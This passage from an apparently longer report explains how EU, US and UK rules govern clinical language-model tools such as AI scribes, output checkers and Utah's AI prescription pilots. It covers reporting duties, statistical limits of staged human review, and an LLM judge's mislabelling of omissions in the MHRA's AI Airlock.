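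A vendor might therefore try to sell its checker as a documentation-quality tool. Article 6(1b) limits this approach, because a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health. Clinicians may read unflagged notes less carefully, so a checker that fails can plausibly do harm even though it writes nothing.

### A hospital that adds its own checker to a scribe

Suppose a hospital buys a class IIa scribe that drafts notes and suggests diagnoses. In November 2028 it connects a checker built by its own staff, which highlights statements that the transcript doesn't support. The vendor redesigned the scribe significantly that September, so the AI Act applies to it. (Assume that the MDR revision hasn't changed this.)

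The hospital should start with the vendor's instructions. If they forbid sending drafts to other software, connecting the checker would probably breach Article 26(1).

If the checker only adds highlights, the scribe works as before and the hospital remains the scribe's deployer. But the checker may itself be a medical device, because it helps clinicians judge whether a suggested diagnosis is sound. Article 5(5) of the MDR allows hospitals to make devices for their own use without a CE mark. The hospital would need a quality management system and documentation, and it couldn't transfer the checker to another organisation. It would also have to justify why no equivalent product on the market could meet its patients' needs, which will become harder as more companies sell checkers.

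The hospital faces more risk if the checker rewrites drafts before clinicians see them. Under Article 16 of the MDR, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. Article 25 of the AI Act has a similar rule for substantial modifications. It is debatable whether an add-on that doesn't change the scribe's code counts as a modification, so the hospital should get advice before it turns on automatic rewriting. If the hospital becomes the provider, the amended Article 25(2) requires the vendor to share technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing.

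Suppose the hospital uses only highlights, and a later update makes the scribe invent drug allergies. Reviewers following up the checker's flags find six invented allergies in a month, after months with none. If the hospital has reason to think the scribe presents an unacceptable risk, it has to inform the vendor and the authority and suspend use of the scribe. If an invented allergy has caused a patient serious harm, the hospital has to tell the vendor immediately and then the authorities. The vendor also has to meet its own deadline under the MDR.

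A neighbouring hospital that uses the same scribe without a checker might never notice the invented allergies, and so would have nothing to report. Article 26(5) requires it to monitor the scribe too, but only on the basis of the vendor's instructions. If those instructions require little monitoring, the hospital could comply and keep using the faulty version.

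## What US and UK rules require of manufacturers and hospitals

A US hospital whose AI scribe starts adding false drug allergies to patients' notes may not have to tell any federal regulator. The federal reporting duty applies only to medical devices, and most scribes probably aren't devices in the US. In England the same scribe would probably count as a device, and national safety standards would apply to it either way.

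### Which tools the FDA treats as devices

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency applies this exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but the Act is. Software has to meet all four of the Act's conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns such as a heart tracing.
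- It works with medical information, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

For clinical language models, the likely results are:

| Tool | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only writes up a consultation | Not a device | It recommends nothing |
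| Summary of a patient's notes for a clinician | Exempt | The clinician can check it against the notes |
| List of possible diagnoses with the evidence for each | Exempt | The clinician can weigh the options |
| A single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable | The FDA doesn't enforce device rules | Only one answer is clinically appropriate |
| Sepsis alarm | Device | The clinician has too little time to review it |
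| Chatbot that advises patients about treatment | Device | The user isn't a health professional |

Drafted replies to patients' messages are harder to classify. A clinician edits them, which favours the exemption, but some messages describe emergencies. The FDA doesn't accept that a clinician can independently review advice on a critical, time-sensitive decision, and a reply to the parent of a child with ketoacidosis would contain such advice.

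At a town hall in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that software using a language model can qualify for the exemption if it sufficiently enables independent review. The agency recommends describing in plain language how the software works and telling the clinician when expected information is missing. A summarising tool that reads only a small share of a patient's notes would presumably have to disclose that.

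The exemption depends on what clinicians are able to review, but they may not review it. The physicians in the patient-message experiment had everything they needed to check the drafts and still missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. The FDA's guidance discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. But the official at the town hall said the agency had no specific recommendations on what usability testing should show. A product could therefore qualify for the exemption because clinicians are able to check its output, without any evidence that they actually check it.

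An oversight layer can be exempt too. The FDA lists warnings about drug allergies and interactions among its examples of exempt software, and a checker that highlights doubtful statements for a clinician might qualify for the same reason. A checker that rewrites a chatbot's answers to patients would probably be part of a device. Stanford's haemorrhage monitor analyses CT scans, so it doesn't qualify for this exemption.

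### What manufacturers and hospitals must report

Part 803 of the FDA's regulations requires a device manufacturer to report a death or serious injury within 30 days if its product may have caused or contributed to it. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

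Within ten working days, a hospital must report a device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a device-related serious injury to the manufacturer. It can report malfunctions voluntarily. Nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres have the same duties, but physicians' offices don't.

Suppose an AI scribe records an aspirin allergy that the patient doesn't have, and a pharmacist notices in time. If the scribe is a medical device, the manufacturer may have to report the malfunction once it learns of it, but the hospital doesn't have to report it to anyone. If the scribe isn't a medical device, neither the manufacturer nor the hospital has to report the error, even if it isn't caught and the patient dies.

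Device manufacturers must also run a quality system that handles complaints and analyses feedback. Since February 2026, the FDA's rules for that system have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard. The FDA can order further surveillance of some higher-risk devices. None of these rules creates a general duty to sample a language model's outputs.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which outlines several possible approaches to monitoring after sale, scaled to the risk. The FDA concedes that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing to be practical, as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). Onitiu and colleagues make a similar objection to the European rules. Comments closed on 19 October, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative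 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance.

The Stanford team behind the haemorrhage monitor notes that few guidelines exist for real-time monitoring, and urges policymakers to consider requiring vendors to enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*). The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to limit any new monitoring standards to devices because it worries that wider duties would divert attention from riskier tools, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Its approach would leave out most AI scribes and record-summary tools, which produce many of the errors that researchers have measured.

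### Other US rules

Several rules apply whether or not a tool is a device:

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, federal rule on patient care decision support tools | Reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination | Binding; these duties began in May 2025 |
| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review all records created with it and tell patients they use it | Binding since September 2025 |
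| Texas House Bill 149 | Providers must tell patients when they use AI in their care | Binding since January 2026 |
| California Assembly Bill 3030 | AI-written messages about a patient's health must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person | Binding since January 2025 |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Local testing, continuing monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events | Voluntary; published September 2025 |

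The federal rule covers health organisations that receive federal funds, including most hospitals. In October 2025 a court struck down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity but left the duties on decision tools in place. Hospitals must look for tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and try to reduce the risk of discrimination. A model that reads whole patient records will usually take in some of these characteristics.

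Checkers can discriminate as well. Fang and colleagues found that their monitor's performance differed between gender, age and racial groups.

The Texas review requirement comes closest to demanding a check of every output, though a person has to do it. The law ties this duty to using AI for diagnosis, so it's debatable whether it covers a doctor whose AI scribe only writes up consultations. It also sets no minimum review time or error detection rate, so a doctor who skims every note may believe they have complied.

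California's law exempts a message from its disclaimer requirement if a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. This exception makes sense only if the provider actually checks the message. In the patient-message experiment, more than a third of participants sent the faulty drafts unedited. If they had been replying to real patients in California, those patients might have received a dangerous answer with no sign that a model wrote it.

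The Joint Commission accredits many US hospitals, so its guidance may be influential even though it is voluntary. Its partner on the guidance is the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals monitor tools for changes in performance, but it doesn't recommend checking each output automatically.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah lets companies reduce clinicians' review of AI outputs in stages. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot there in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the app analyses photographs of the patient's face along with their medical history, and refers severe cases to a doctor. The app is therefore more than a clinical language model, but its oversight plan could apply to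 one.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly. A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly, for at least eight weeks.
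3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that sampling in the last stage is weekly rather than monthly. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

Suppose reviewers find no serious errors in the first *n* cases. The highest error rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

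(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For 100 cases, *p* is 3.0%. For 500 it is 0.6%, or one patient in 167. Clean runs are therefore good evidence against common errors but weak evidence against rare ones:

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 100 cases | Chance in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If the AI makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 prescriptions, it has a 61% chance of reaching the last stage without making one.

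This calculation assumes reviewers notice every error. If they noticed only a third, as the physicians editing patient messages did, the plausible rates would rise to about 9% after 100 clean cases and 1.8% after 500. Two reviewers should do better than one, but both see the AI's prescription before they judge it. The company would get stronger evidence by having physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, then comparing the two.

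The agreement target is also less strict than it sounds. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. The target also counts a disagreement over which cream to use the same as an objection to a drug the patient is allergic to, though the separate limit on serious adverse events helps if harm appears quickly.

If the last stage runs for nine months with 1,000 prescriptions a month, and one in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, the AI would make about nine such errors. Reviewers would read 900 of the 9,000 prescriptions, and there is a 39% chance that their sample would contain none of the nine errors. They might still learn of one from a reported side effect.

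This trade-off may be reasonable for acne creams, since the likely harms are mild and patients can message a physician. It would be a poor template for insulin or blood thinners. A state that wants to rule out an error rate above one in 1,000, at the same confidence, needs about 3,000 error-free cases before it loosens the review.

In Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. This rule is better in one respect, because pooling all drugs can hide a problem with one of them. If 5% of Nolla's first 500 patients receive a particular cream, reviewers see only about 25 such prescriptions, and finding no errors in 25 cases can't rule out an error rate of 11%.

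In Doctronic's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That rate would miss Nolla's 95% target. The sample was small and the company's own physicians reviewed the recommendations, but Utah has begun an independent review.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a binding 12-month contract with Nolla. It makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. It waives only certain state rules. The FDA reads the Cures Act as not exempting software that analyses medical images or advises patients, so federal device law probably also applies to Nolla's app.

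### Safety standards in England

Under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, suppliers and health organisations in England must meet clinical safety standards for health software, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the supplier and DCB0160 covers the organisation that uses the product. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a hospital should check that it has the current versions.

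Each standard requires a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The supplier keeps a hazard log of the ways its product could harm patients, the estimated likelihood and severity of each harm, and what it has done to reduce the risk. It then argues in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. The hospital does the same for its own setting. Both must collect and review safety concerns after launch and revisit their safety cases when the product changes.

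An AI scribe could invent a drug allergy, and the supplier might list clinician review as the control for that hazard. A safety officer who knows the evidence on how often clinicians miss errors in drafts shouldn't accept that control alone. One option would be to add an automated checker and record its measured detection rate in the hazard log. The standards set no maximum error rate and leave this decision to the safety officer's judgement.

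In its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England expects suppliers to comply with DCB0129 and buyers with DCB0160. It also expects health organisations to keep monitoring the product in use, and asks clinicians to review each output before relying on it. Many of the duties listed in the guidance are legal requirements, though the guidance itself isn't law.

Under UK guidance, a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device, while one that only transcribes speech probably isn't. Nearly every scribe in this field summarises. A product that the FDA does not oversee may therefore still need to be registered with the UK device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

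Since June 2025, regulations in Great Britain have required device manufacturers to follow a surveillance plan and report serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and threats to public health. Hospitals can report device problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme but are not required to. NHS organisations also record patient safety incidents in a national system.

### The AI Airlock and its LLM judge

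The MHRA uses a programme called the AI Airlock to test how well its rules suit AI. In the programme, companies and regulators work through real products together. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025, and its findings aren't formal guidance (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report*, 2025).

In one pilot project, Philips used a language model to create artificial radiology reports for testing and tried an LLM judge to assess their quality. According to the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), the artificial reports were promising but the judge "had some limitations". One limitation, described by Fox and colleagues, was that the judge treated omissions as a failure of groundedness. Unlike radiologists, it did not distinguish between leaving something out and including something unsupported.

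Suppose a scan shows a fractured rib and a small lung nodule, and the report's conclusion mentions only the rib. Everything in the conclusion is true, but the patient may never get a follow-up scan for the nodule. If the judge labels the conclusion unsupported, an automatic rewriting step might look for a false statement to delete instead of adding the nodule. The wrong label would also inflate the product's measured hallucination rate and undercount its omissions.

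In the omission benchmark, LLM judges mostly failed to detect that anything was missing. The Airlock's judge made a different mistake. One case study with artificial reports can't show how common that confusion is, and newer models may do better. But it does show why a manufacturer that offers an LLM judge's scores as safety evidence should compare them with clinicians' labels separately for each kind of error.

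The second phase ended in March 2026 and covered seven technologies, including AI note-taking, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). The MHRA also held a workshop on products that drift beyond their intended purpose, partly to find early signs of drift in real use. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* acknowledges that a manufacturer's intent doesn't always determine what a language model produces. A log of clinicians' questions could show early signs of drift, for instance if doctors began asking a summarising tool for diagnoses.

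### Who has to check what

| | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| Device manufacturer | Handle complaints; report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Follow a surveillance plan; report serious incidents |
| Supplier of clinical software that isn't a device | No general federal monitoring duty | Keep a safety case; review concerns after launch |
| Hospital's monitoring | Reasonable efforts against discrimination; wider monitoring is voluntary | Manage clinical risks, including after launch |
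| Hospital's reports | Device-related deaths and serious injuries | Patient safety incidents; reports to the MHRA are voluntary |
| A clinician must read each output | Texas, for AI-created records when AI is used for diagnosis | Expected by NHS England's guidance |
| Software must check each output | No | No |

England's approach suits AI scribes better because the duty to manage risk still applies when a product falls outside device law. The US has the clearer reporting duty for hospitals, but it applies only to devices and only after someone has suffered serious harm.

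No general rule in the US, UK or EU requires software to check each of a clinical language model's outputs. A checker can still become compulsory for a particular product. If an English supplier's safety case relies on a checker to control the risk of invented allergies, a hospital that wants to switch it off because clinicians complain about false alarms would first have to reassess the risk and show that something else controls it.
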